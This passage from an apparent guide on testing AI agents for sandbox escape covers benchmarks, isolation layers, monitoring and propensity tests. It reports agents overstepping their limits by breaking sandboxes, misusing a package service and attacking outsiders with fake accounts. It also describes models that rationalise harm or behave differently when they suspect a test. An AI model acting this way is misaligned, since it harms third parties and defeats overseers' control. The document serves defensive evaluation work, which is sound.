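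Trail of Bits counts all three as escapes, but the first exploit never worked cleanly, so two is a safer count. The researcher also ran the agent against Firecracker, where it used other kernel flaws to lock up the machine but didn't escape.

These results show that "fully patched" needs a definition. Debian's developers had not shipped some existing fixes, partly because nobody had marked them as security fixes. The payroll company's engineers should record the version of each component they test instead of just calling it "patched".

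The test is also a reason to be careful when drawing lessons from past sandbox escapes by humans. Removing devices and features made the target smaller, as the hypervisor record suggested it would, but the agent still found enough flaws in what was left and combined them in about 12 hours.

This was one researcher's test on one machine, and the agent had advantages that the payroll company's agent would lack. It started outside the virtual machine, with access to the host, and somebody restarted the computer when it crashed. The researcher had also switched off the host's protections against processor flaws, though the final exploits didn't rely on this. The setup is closest to an outsider preparing an exploit on a spare copy of the boundary. We can't infer from it how likely an agent confined inside the virtual machine would be to escape overnight, or how the same model would do against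 the payroll company's ESXi.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than its target, because otherwise an agent may find it easier to attack the environment. This requirement is easy to meet when the target is a deliberately misconfigured container, but much harder when it is a current hypervisor.

### Public and private tasks

AISI publishes SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks but keeps a private set for its own evaluations. Publishing tasks lets other people repeat a result, find faults like those in SandboxBench and test their own products. But public tasks also end up in the data that developers use to train models, and a high score may then reflect memorization more than skill.

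An agent can fairly use some kinds of memory in an escape test. If it remembers a famous kernel exploit, it could use it against any operator who hasn't installed the fix, so remembering it is part of the danger. But if it remembers the benchmark's own solution, the score is much weaker evidence of what it could do on other systems. Evaluators can check for this by changing details of a public task that don't affect the flaw. If the success rate drops sharply, the agent was probably relying on those details.

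Testing models on recent flaws also limits the effect of memory. Cheng and colleagues used 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold digital money) that became public after their models' training data ended. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built a private test from recently disclosed serious flaws for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra used two zero-days during that test, so even a task designed around known flaws can become a test of finding new ones.

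With private tasks, though, outsiders can't check whether the tasks are solvable or whether the scorer works, and a developer could choose tasks that make its model look good. The tasks also need to stay private, and an evaluator should assume that a capable agent will look for the answers wherever it can reach. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to look for ExploitGym's answers. A sensible compromise is to publish the design and a few sample tasks, and let only an independent reviewer inspect the rest.

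### What to build after saturation

Harder benchmarks built from a fixed set of known flaws may also now be useful for only a few months before the best models solve them. In May 2026, Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, well ahead of any other model. By September, according to Campus Technology, Astra had a perfect score.

One replacement is FrontierCyber, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes. It has no planted flaws and sets security objectives on real software and hardware without prescribing a route. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved and neither model solved any in the top category, so the test can still show improvement. Its weakness, shared by every patched target, is that nobody knows whether an unsolved challenge has a solution within the agent's budget.

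The payroll company should keep a few of the saturated tasks and mix them in with the others to check that the test is working. An agent that can escape through an exposed Docker daemon should do so every time it's tested on one. If it fails, something is probably wrong with the prompt, the tools or the safeguards, and the engineers shouldn't trust its failure to escape from a patched machine either.

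For new planted tasks, the engineers should start with the layers the published benchmarks barely cover. They could put a flaw in a copy of the package service, or write a backup script that trusts a file in the agent's workspace. They should also build tasks that require two steps, such as leaving the container and then attacking a service from the virtual machine around it. All 18 SandboxEscapeBench tasks end once the agent gets from the container to its host, but the payroll company's agent would still have to cross a hypervisor or firewall.

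Repeated trials of one task often give the same result, so the engineers should use many different tasks. If they set aside 400 of their 2,000 short trials for planted weaknesses, 40 tasks with ten trials each would probably teach them more than four tasks with 100 each. At the $10 per trial assumed earlier, those runs would cost up to $4,000, and specialists would also need time to build the tasks and confirm that each has a solution. The other 1,600 short trials and all 200 long ones could go to a patched copy of the real boundary. If one ordinary run in 10,000 would escape, moving 400 trials would lower the short trials' chance of catching it only from 18% to 15%, and the engineers would get a much better measure of what the agent can do.

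## Running the test so that a real escape does no harm

In each of their 2,200 trials, the payroll company's engineers will ask a capable agent to escape the sandbox, give it tools for doing so and switch off the vendor's misuse filter. An agent that escapes may still have most of its tokens left to use outside.

An ordinary coding test can rely on its sandbox to limit damage, but an escape evaluation needs a second boundary around the sandbox because the agent is trying to break the first. The outer boundary must be stronger than the inner one and must not share its weaknesses. After its own incident, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

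Sandboxes have had hidden flaws so often that the outer sandbox probably has one too, which makes it hard to guarantee that a real escape will do no harm. But the engineers can make sure that breaking the outer sandbox requires a different exploit from breaking the inner one, and that an agent that breaks both finds little of value.

### Choosing the outer layer

SandboxEscapeBench puts its breakable container inside a virtual machine. An agent that exploits the container's old kernel becomes root on a machine that exists only for the test, and would then have to break the hypervisor to go further. A second container around the first would add much less protection, because both would run on the same kernel and one exploit could defeat both.

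Past escapes support using a virtual machine as the outer barrier when testing containers. Copy Fail, for example, crossed container boundaries, but a virtual machine would have confined it. The payroll company has a harder problem, because its boundary already includes a virtual machine on ESXi. Thach's winning exploit in 2026 also ran code in a second virtual machine on the same host, so adding another virtual machine to the company's host would be a poor safeguard.

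| Boundary under test | Outer layer with the same weak point | Better outer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Container settings, runtime or Linux kernel | A second container on the same kernel | A virtual machine with few devices |
| Hypervisor | Another virtual machine on the same host | A separate physical machine that holds nothing else |
| Package service or proxy | A firewall that the service's administrator account can change | A firewall on another machine, with its own administrator account |

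For the long trials, which last several days, the engineers should use the separate physical machine and erase it afterwards, because the agent in Trail of Bits' test needed only about 12 hours to get through current versions of QEMU and KVM.

Testers should also count only the protections that would still work if the agent took over the layer inside them. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic enforces two of them from outside the guest's kernel, so an agent that became root in the guest could undo the other four.

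An agent can get past two strong layers through a single service that both allow, as OpenAI's agents did in July through the package service. OpenAI now requires separate network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of machines, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that both layers allow.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three free add-ons for Inspect, so evaluators don't have to build all this themselves. One runs groups of containers with Docker, one runs larger container systems with Kubernetes, and one runs virtual machines with Proxmox for high-risk tests. Proxmox relies on KVM, so it would be a bad outer layer for a test of KVM.

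AISI's accompanying protocol rates isolation separately for the tools an agent may use, its access to the host and its access to the network. An escape test can therefore allow many tools while still tightly restricting access to the host and network. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests, so an operator can cut off an agent without reaching into a machine it may control. Programs that the agent has already started may keep running, though, so the operator also needs a way to switch off the machine. AISI warns that agents may one day attack Inspect's own code through the results they send back. Inspect therefore belongs on the engineers' list of things to protect, along with the other host tools that handle untrusted output.

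### Before the first trial

The test should start with no internet access, unlike the open access that AISI allowed in July. OpenAI first responded to its own July incident by denying all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes. Under its later plan, high-risk workloads cannot reach the internet even indirectly, and have only a service that supplies cached material where a task needs it. The payroll company's agent needs software libraries, so the engineers can load them onto a package service inside the test network with no outside connection.

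Runs should not share credentials or services either. OpenAI removed its agents' shared password from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the agents still shared the package service, and by 8 July they were leaving messages in its folder names. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's cache, and used it to regain administrator rights. A new password would not have prevented this. Each trial needs its own copy of the service, which the engineers destroy afterwards. If they want a group of 20 agents to share notes, they can give the group its own channel and erase it with everything else.

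Any credentials the agent needs should be useless elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Anthropic keeps a Cowork user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session.

The outer layer also needs current patches, even when the inner layer is deliberately outdated. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a published kernel flaw to break out of the package service's container. If somebody has demonstrated an escape from the outer layer and no fix exists, as with ESXi in mid-2026, the engineers should switch products or postpone the trials.

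Someone then has to check from inside the sandbox that the stated limits hold. Anthropic's models were left with internet access at Irregular because both companies believed they had none. According to Sibenco, an incident involving Meta also arose in Irregular's environment, so one supplier's setup may have misled three developers. The check has to be repeated because, as OpenAI notes, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and AISI used frontier models in July to look for wrong settings on its research platform.

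The check should cover what an agent can learn as well as what it can reach. In April, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on that platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Tasks should be solvable. The trouble at OpenAI began with unsolvable tasks. In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't open, and it attacked the package service to get at them. ExploitGym had the same fault on a larger scale. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Longer runs may explain some of this difference, because agents that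 spent more tokens on reasoning also joined the board more often.

This is a problem for the payroll company, because its 1,800 trials against the real boundary could all be impossible, and 200 of them give the agent 100 million tokens to keep trying. The engineers can reduce the pressure on the agent by letting it finish with an honest report of what it tried and why it failed. They should still treat these trials as the most dangerous and give them the strongest outer layer.

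The last preparation is a written scope that names the systems the agent may attack and forbids everything else. A clearer prompt might have helped in AISI's incident, but the Australian guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. The scope is at least as useful to staff, who need it to decide quickly whether something they see on a screen is part of the test. At AISI, technical leads and a senior person responsible for the risk make the sandboxing decisions for each evaluation, and the payroll company could have people in the same roles sign the scope.

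### While the agent is running

OpenAI's on-call staff may have let a run continue after the alert in June because people expect network scanning in a hacking test. An escape evaluation will produce even more activity that looks like an attack, because the agent is attacking its sandbox.

The engineers should decide beforehand which events are results and which are emergencies. If the agent leaves the inner sandbox, they record the route and end the trial, unless the task has a planned second step. If anything touches the outer boundary in a way the test's scope doesn't allow, they stop the trial immediately and investigate afterwards.

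OpenAI's new rules allow a somewhat slower response. OpenAI uses AI monitors to read the agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate in hindsight.

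A delay of up to an hour may suit a company with thousands of valuable training runs, but it is too long for an escape test, because Mythos 5's malicious package spread to real systems in about that time. At the prices assumed earlier, a false alarm would cost the payroll company at most $10 in tokens for a short trial and $200 for a long one, so it can afford to stop the trial before investigating the alarm.

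Strong isolation makes monitoring harder. Companies that wanted to use Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect the logs later, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. The engineers can instead monitor the agent from outside by recording the commands that Inspect sends into the sandbox and the traffic that reaches the firewall. They should keep those records where the agent can't alter them.

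Neither people nor automatic reviewers catch everything. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93% of its requests for permission, paying less attention as the requests piled up. An automatic reviewer that Anthropic built to reduce the burden stops about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Such a reviewer is worth using, but it misses about 17% of those actions, which is a good reason to have a firewall behind it.

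Someone who understands the test needs to be responsible for responding to alerts, as OpenAI's incomplete response on 5 July showed. OpenAI is now specifying which teams must join a response and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page. For overnight trials, the payroll company should name one person and a deputy, let either stop a run without asking permission, and have the machine shut down if neither responds. The Australian guidance adds that operators should test the emergency shutdown. A rehearsal would show whether the person on duty can trigger the shutdown from home at night.

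That person also needs a list of outsiders to call. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that after the AISI incident, AISI staff notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there and inform the affected users.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has made the three changes it promised: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI calls this a first phase and has resumed most of its evaluations. The pause lasted about eight weeks, a substantial interruption for an institute whose job is to test new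 models before the public gets them.

OpenAI acted fastest on what it could switch off. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment. It later removed the package service from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model that had driven the attack. Its longer plan assumes that agents may take over any single machine, or a whole cluster, and tries to leave them few ways out. When OpenAI published the plan, it had not yet delivered some parts, including the tools for halting a whole class of evaluations at once. Those tools are important because slow and partial responses had let the July incident grow.

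Anthropic's July disclosure lists measures that could have prevented its incidents, but does not show that Anthropic adopted them. Anthropic's longer account of how it contains Claude was published before the disclosure, so it can't show what the company did afterwards.

### What an offline test can miss

All these precautions make the test less like the world the agent will work in. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success in a test proves a minimum level of ability, but that it is unclear how far ability shown in one setting carries over to another. An agent that fails offline might succeed with a search engine, because it could look up a kernel flaw published after its training ended and adapt somebody else's exploit, much as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. The engineers can restore some of the realism by giving the agent a saved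 library of security research that they update before each batch of trials.

Testers can also simulate the outside world. An attack on a simulated service can't harm outsiders, and designers can fill the service with decoys that record what the agent does. AISI moved in this direction before its incident. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that simple capture-the-flag challenges lacked realism and rarely represented defenders' monitoring, so AISI built practice networks with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

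AISI's follow-up to its own incident is good evidence that testers can use simulation to study behaviour first seen on the open internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation with simulated targets, and Mythos 5 again frequently attacked people outside its task.

One objection is that an agent may behave differently if it realises that a service is fake. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but it had concluded the same about real people in July, and its reasons were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model treats the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

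A more serious objection, and the best argument for some real access, is that designers simulate only what they have thought of. Before the upload from Claude Cowork's workspace, Anthropic's engineers thought of their list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. If they had built a simulation of their own service with that in mind, they might well have left out file uploads, and a test against it would have found nothing.

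The engineers could keep real access narrow by allowing one outside site whose owner has agreed to the test, accepting only requests that carry the trial's own token, and having someone watch throughout. Anthropic's repair to Cowork is similar in that its proxy now rejects any key except the one issued to the virtual machine. OpenAI is stricter with high-risk work, but decides case by case whether other research workloads can fetch live pages.

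The payroll company would probably do best to run real copies of its own software, including the package service, because an imitation wouldn't have the same flaws. It can simulate everything else. In a small separate series of tests, the engineers could give the agent an ordinary bug to fix, with access to the real library site and the vendor's filter switched on. Neither series would combine a hacking task with an open route to the internet, as the incidents at AISI and Irregular did. This split wouldn't realistically test an agent that an outsider has told to escape while the real site is within reach. The engineers should try that case only against the simulated site.

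## Whether the agent tries, as well as whether it can

Everyone who enters Pwn2Own is trying to win, so the contest's records don't include anyone who could have escaped from ESXi but chose not to. An AI agent may be able to leave its sandbox but keep working on its assigned task, or it may try to leave without being asked. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach a remote chatbot.

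The payroll company instructs the agent to escape in all 2,200 trials, so the trials measure the agent's ability. SandboxEscapeBench also measures ability, since Marchand and colleagues assume a motivated, adversarial agent. The engineers need a different test to measure propensity, which is how often an agent tries to leave when nobody has asked it to.

### When the two can be multiplied

One could add a third probability to the earlier calculation: *t*, the chance that the agent tries to leave during an ordinary run. The chance of an escape would then be *w* × *t* × *a*. If a weakness is certain to be present (*w* = 1), an agent that tries in one run out of 100 and succeeds in one attempt out of ten would escape, on average, once in 1,000 runs.

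This is correct only if *a* is the success rate of the attempts the agent makes unasked. Evaluators usually measure *a* by telling the agent to escape. Using that figure assumes the agent would try equally hard on its own, and that the model, prompt, tools and safeguards are the same in both tests. It also assumes the agent isn't more likely to try in the runs where it is more likely to succeed.

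That last assumption can cause a large error. Suppose that in a tenth of the payroll company's jobs, the agent needs a library that the package service won't supply, and it has a password for the service. It has both a reason and the means to misuse the service, so it tries in 50% of those jobs and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. In all other jobs, both rates are 1%. Averaged over all jobs, *t* is 5.9% and *a* is 2.9%, so multiplying them gives an escape rate of 0.17%. The true rate is 1%, about six times higher. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position in 2026, when the package service both hindered their tasks and gave them a way out.

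An agent might also try only when it expects to succeed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would undermine safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed sabotage. But UK AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might not catch. For such a model, *t* would rise with *a*, so a low *t* measured against a strong boundary would not apply to a weak one.

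### Siren

Anthropic's Siren, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), avoids some of these problems by observing what agents do when an escape is easy. It gives them ordinary tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, gives the fullest set of numbers. The test, Siren, has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines. The bait is a credential, a file or an imitation of an internet service. The task does not permit the agent to leave, but the prompt may add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic combined these elements into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios and ran six Claude models through them without the safeguards of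 its released products. A hardened outer sandbox surrounds the weakened one, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from misaligned use. If the payroll company's agent looked in a folder beyond its sandbox, it would be reaching outside. It would be misaligned use if the agent then used a key from that folder in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

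The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Faisal also reports a separate escape test of more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 only 3.1%.

The payroll company's claim fails as soon as the agent reaches something on the forbidden list, so the engineers should give more weight to the 21% to 32% range than to the smaller figures. Neither range can be used to predict how often an agent will escape in ordinary use, because every Siren scenario gives the agent both an opening and a reason to take it. The 1,700 scenarios also share 26 sandboxes, so they are less varied than a reader might expect from the total.

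### What a few rules changed

Some of those agents may not have known where the boundary was. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the system prompt and added six rules, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. One of the rules was to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given".

Other wording in the prompt also affected how often the agent reached outside. Some prompts gave the agent wide powers over its machine, or asked for an exhaustive search and a list of the places it had looked. Removing that text cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by at most six points.

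Anthropic also gave agents a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, so that an agent had an option besides exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. The tool lowered the rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. A third measure, auto mode, checks an agent's actions before they run. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of misaligned use. Those tests replayed recorded runs, so an agent could not try something else after a block.

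With all three measures in place, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. The payroll company should copy the rules and the reporting tool, which cost almost nothing. But an operator who later tells the agent to "search everywhere" for the cause of a crash could undo part of the benefit without changing the sandbox.

### Replaying the AISI incident

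Siren's tasks are routine, but the AISI incident of July 2026 raised the question of how far an agent will go beyond its targets when its task is to attack something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the run with the fake accounts most closely and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

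Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed that run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. In long runs, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary so that the model has room to continue. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. A simulator answered the model's commands. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing, and separately asked the model about the maintainer.

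After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in every replay. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 replays.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An evaluator can't measure how likely a model is to attack by asking it what it would do.

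Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that gives instructions to Claude, although many human programmers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had little information about the training.

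The replays start after the agent has already chosen its victim, so they measure whether it will stop, which is easier to test than whether it would have started. A second experiment covers more of the path. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

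| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
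| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way, so it may not be as safe as the other model at 0%. It might have gone further with better skills or an easier target. A model can therefore score low on a propensity test because it lacks ability, just as a capable model can look weak on SandboxEscapeBench because it quits early. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended when it ran out of room for text.

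Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios but attacked outsiders in only 0.3% of AISI's. These results are compatible, because delivering malicious code to a stranger is much more serious than using a stray key. But they show that a model doesn't have a single propensity that an evaluator can measure once and reuse.

### Models that suspect a test

A model's suspicions can distort these results in either direction. It may attack more freely if it thinks its victims are fake, or behave better if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct.

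GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. The newer Claude models' figures may be too low, because these models often suspected that AISI was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, and when asked afterwards about the test's purpose, it identified it in only 45% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models improved or just recognised the test.

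XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic is more cautious about Siren, where it thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped but hasn't established the cause. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a blog commentary, reports that Anthropic also warns that its newer models may be more careful because they suspect they are being tested.

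Some evidence suggests that training really did help. *Deviant Machines* (2026) summarises Anthropic's replications of the incidents at Irregular, in which newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs and Mythos 5 in about 80%. But the newer models may have recognised those replications as tests too. The effect of Siren's rules is easier to trust because it is measured by comparing each model with itself, although a list of rules about the sandbox could also make a model suspect that someone is watching it.

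Models sometimes call their surroundings a simulation even when the work is real. OpenAI found these remarks in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, so such a remark during a test doesn't show that the model would behave better in real use.

### Whether low propensity counts as containment

One reason to count whether an agent tries to escape is that nearly every large hypervisor and kernel probably has an exploitable flaw. An operator who ignores the agent's behaviour is therefore relying entirely on those flaws being hard to find. An agent that doesn't exploit the openings it finds is safer than one that does, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that sandboxes are sometimes insecure in ways that are hard to anticipate.

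Developers already use this argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 combines evidence about how the model behaves with evidence that it cannot undermine the assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR found several of the supporting claims weak and asked for a deeper investigation of whether the model recognises tests.

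Records of real runs also give some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no incidents as serious as the four already known. The runs differed in model, setup and opportunity, so this result shouldn't be read as a rate of four in 481 million. BTW Media raised the same objection to turning the earlier, smaller search into a percentage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool and worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.

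The case against counting propensity is that it can change while the sandbox stays the same. In Siren, a few sentences in a prompt moved it by more than 20 points. It also changes from one model to the next, sometimes for the worse. In AISI's challenges, the attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, though greater ability and Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation may explain part of the rise.

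The effect of task pressure is harder to judge. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks may have pushed its agents towards more creative methods. In Siren, however, deadlines made little difference. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because an agent in Siren still has a task that the bait would make easier, even without a deadline.

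An agent's low propensity to escape also protects least against outsiders. Someone who hides instructions in a customer's code is trying to make the agent attempt an escape it wouldn't otherwise attempt. All of the payroll company's 100,000 runs would use the same model, so one bad change to the prompt could affect every run that night.

The second position is stronger when the claim is that an agent *cannot* get out. A low propensity to try escaping reduces the number of escapes an operator should expect, and operators should consider it when choosing a model. But the engineers should report it separately from the boundary's strength, along with the prompt and model version. Anthropic says that Siren's measures don't replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly.

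| Test | Claim it can support | What could invalidate the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent told to escape through a planted weakness | The agent can exploit this kind of weakness, or failed to within this budget. | A better model, more tokens or stronger encouragement |
| Agent told to escape from a patched copy of the boundary | This boundary withstood this agent at this budget. | The same changes, or a new flaw or setting |
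| Routine work beside an easy opening, as in Siren | With this prompt, the agent took such openings at this rate. | A new prompt, model or kind of task, or suspicion of a test |
| Replay of an incident | These facts or instructions did, or did not, stop the agent. | A different starting point, or suspicion of a test |
| Search of records from real use | Attempts that the search could recognise were this common. | Hidden attempts, or runs that offered no opening |

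Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual safety training. These suit the first two tests because they are less likely to refuse, but they would be useless for the third, which has to use the model that the company will deploy. The payroll company can build a small version of that third test from its own bug-fixing jobs, its real system prompt and a decoy password in a weakened copy of the package service. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, even if the boundary hasn't changed.

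## Scoring more than escaped or not

Suppose the payroll company tests two models on its 40 planted tasks, with ten trials per task, and each model escapes in 80 of its 400 trials, a score of 20%. Model A escapes in every trial on eight tasks and never on the other 32, while Model B escapes in two of the ten trials on every task. The score doesn't show that Model B exploited all 40 weaknesses and Model A only eight. It also doesn't show how far each model got in its 320 failed trials, or whether it tried to escape.

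Real results can hide as much. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divided the work of exploiting a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into 16 capabilities, grouped in five stages. V8 has a small sandbox of its own, so one stage covers control inside that sandbox and the next covers reach beyond it. The table counts the flaws, out of 41, on which selected models got to each stage at least once in three runs:

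| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside V8's sandbox | Reached beyond that sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

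Five of these models score zero in the last column, so that column alone can't distinguish them. Counting a triggered flaw as success would make GPT-5.5 look almost three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that triggering a flaw shows only that someone can reach or reproduce it, and that using it to do harm takes much more.

### How bounty programmes grade partial success

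Bounty programmes have graded partial success for years, because a sponsor wants to hear about a dangerous flaw before anyone turns it into a full escape. kvmCTF, the programme for attacks on Linux's KVM hypervisor that paid for Januscape, has six tiers. Google set the current amounts in June 2024, and SC Media reported an earlier set when Google first announced the programme in October 2023:

| What the attacker achieves on the host | 2023 plan | 2024 reward |
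|---|---|---|
| Full escape | $99,999 | $250,000 |
| Writing anywhere in memory | $34,999 | $100,000 |
| Reading anywhere in memory | $24,999 | $50,000 |
| Writing only near the flawed object (a "relative" write) | not listed | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host (denial of service) | $14,999 | $20,000 |
| Reading only near the flawed object | not listed | $10,000 |

The weaker results can be hard to detect from outside, since a program may read a few bytes too many and carry on normally. Google therefore offers a host with a memory-error detector enabled, and an attacker who triggers it can collect a flag as proof.

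Apple has built a similar system, called Target Flags, into its operating systems. The flag a researcher captures confirms how much control they gained, such as reading and writing memory or running code, and corresponds to a reward. Apple will also pay for part of an exploit chain straight away, then reassess the reward if the researcher completes the chain before the fix comes out.

The payroll company's engineers can use the same idea for their own boundary:

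1. The agent triggers a weakness, and a log or detector records it.
2. The agent reads or changes something limited on the far side of a layer.
3. The agent takes over the next layer, such as the virtual machine around its container.
4. The agent reaches something on the company's out-of-reach list, which is an escape.

Testers can put a different random string at each of the last three stages and change the strings for every trial. ExploitBench also changes its secrets at each check, so an agent can't earn credit by repeating an old answer. An agent that misuses a permitted channel may skip straight to the fourth stage, because uploading a file to an approved address doesn't require any of the others. The stages therefore measure attacks on the kernel and hypervisor better than they measure misuse of the package service.

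### Near misses

GPT-5.5 has a zero in the ExploitBench table, but in one run it reached every stage except running its own code. When Lee and Brumley replaced their standard test software with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the same model ran its own code through the same flaw for $17.80. An evaluator who had recorded only "failed" would have had no warning that changing the test software could produce a full exploit.

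The later stages can be close together. Mythos Preview gained control inside V8's sandbox on 35 flaws, got beyond the sandbox on 21 of them, and ran its own code on 18 of those 21. But the weaker models often triggered flaws and got no further, so reaching an early stage is a much less urgent warning than reaching a late one.

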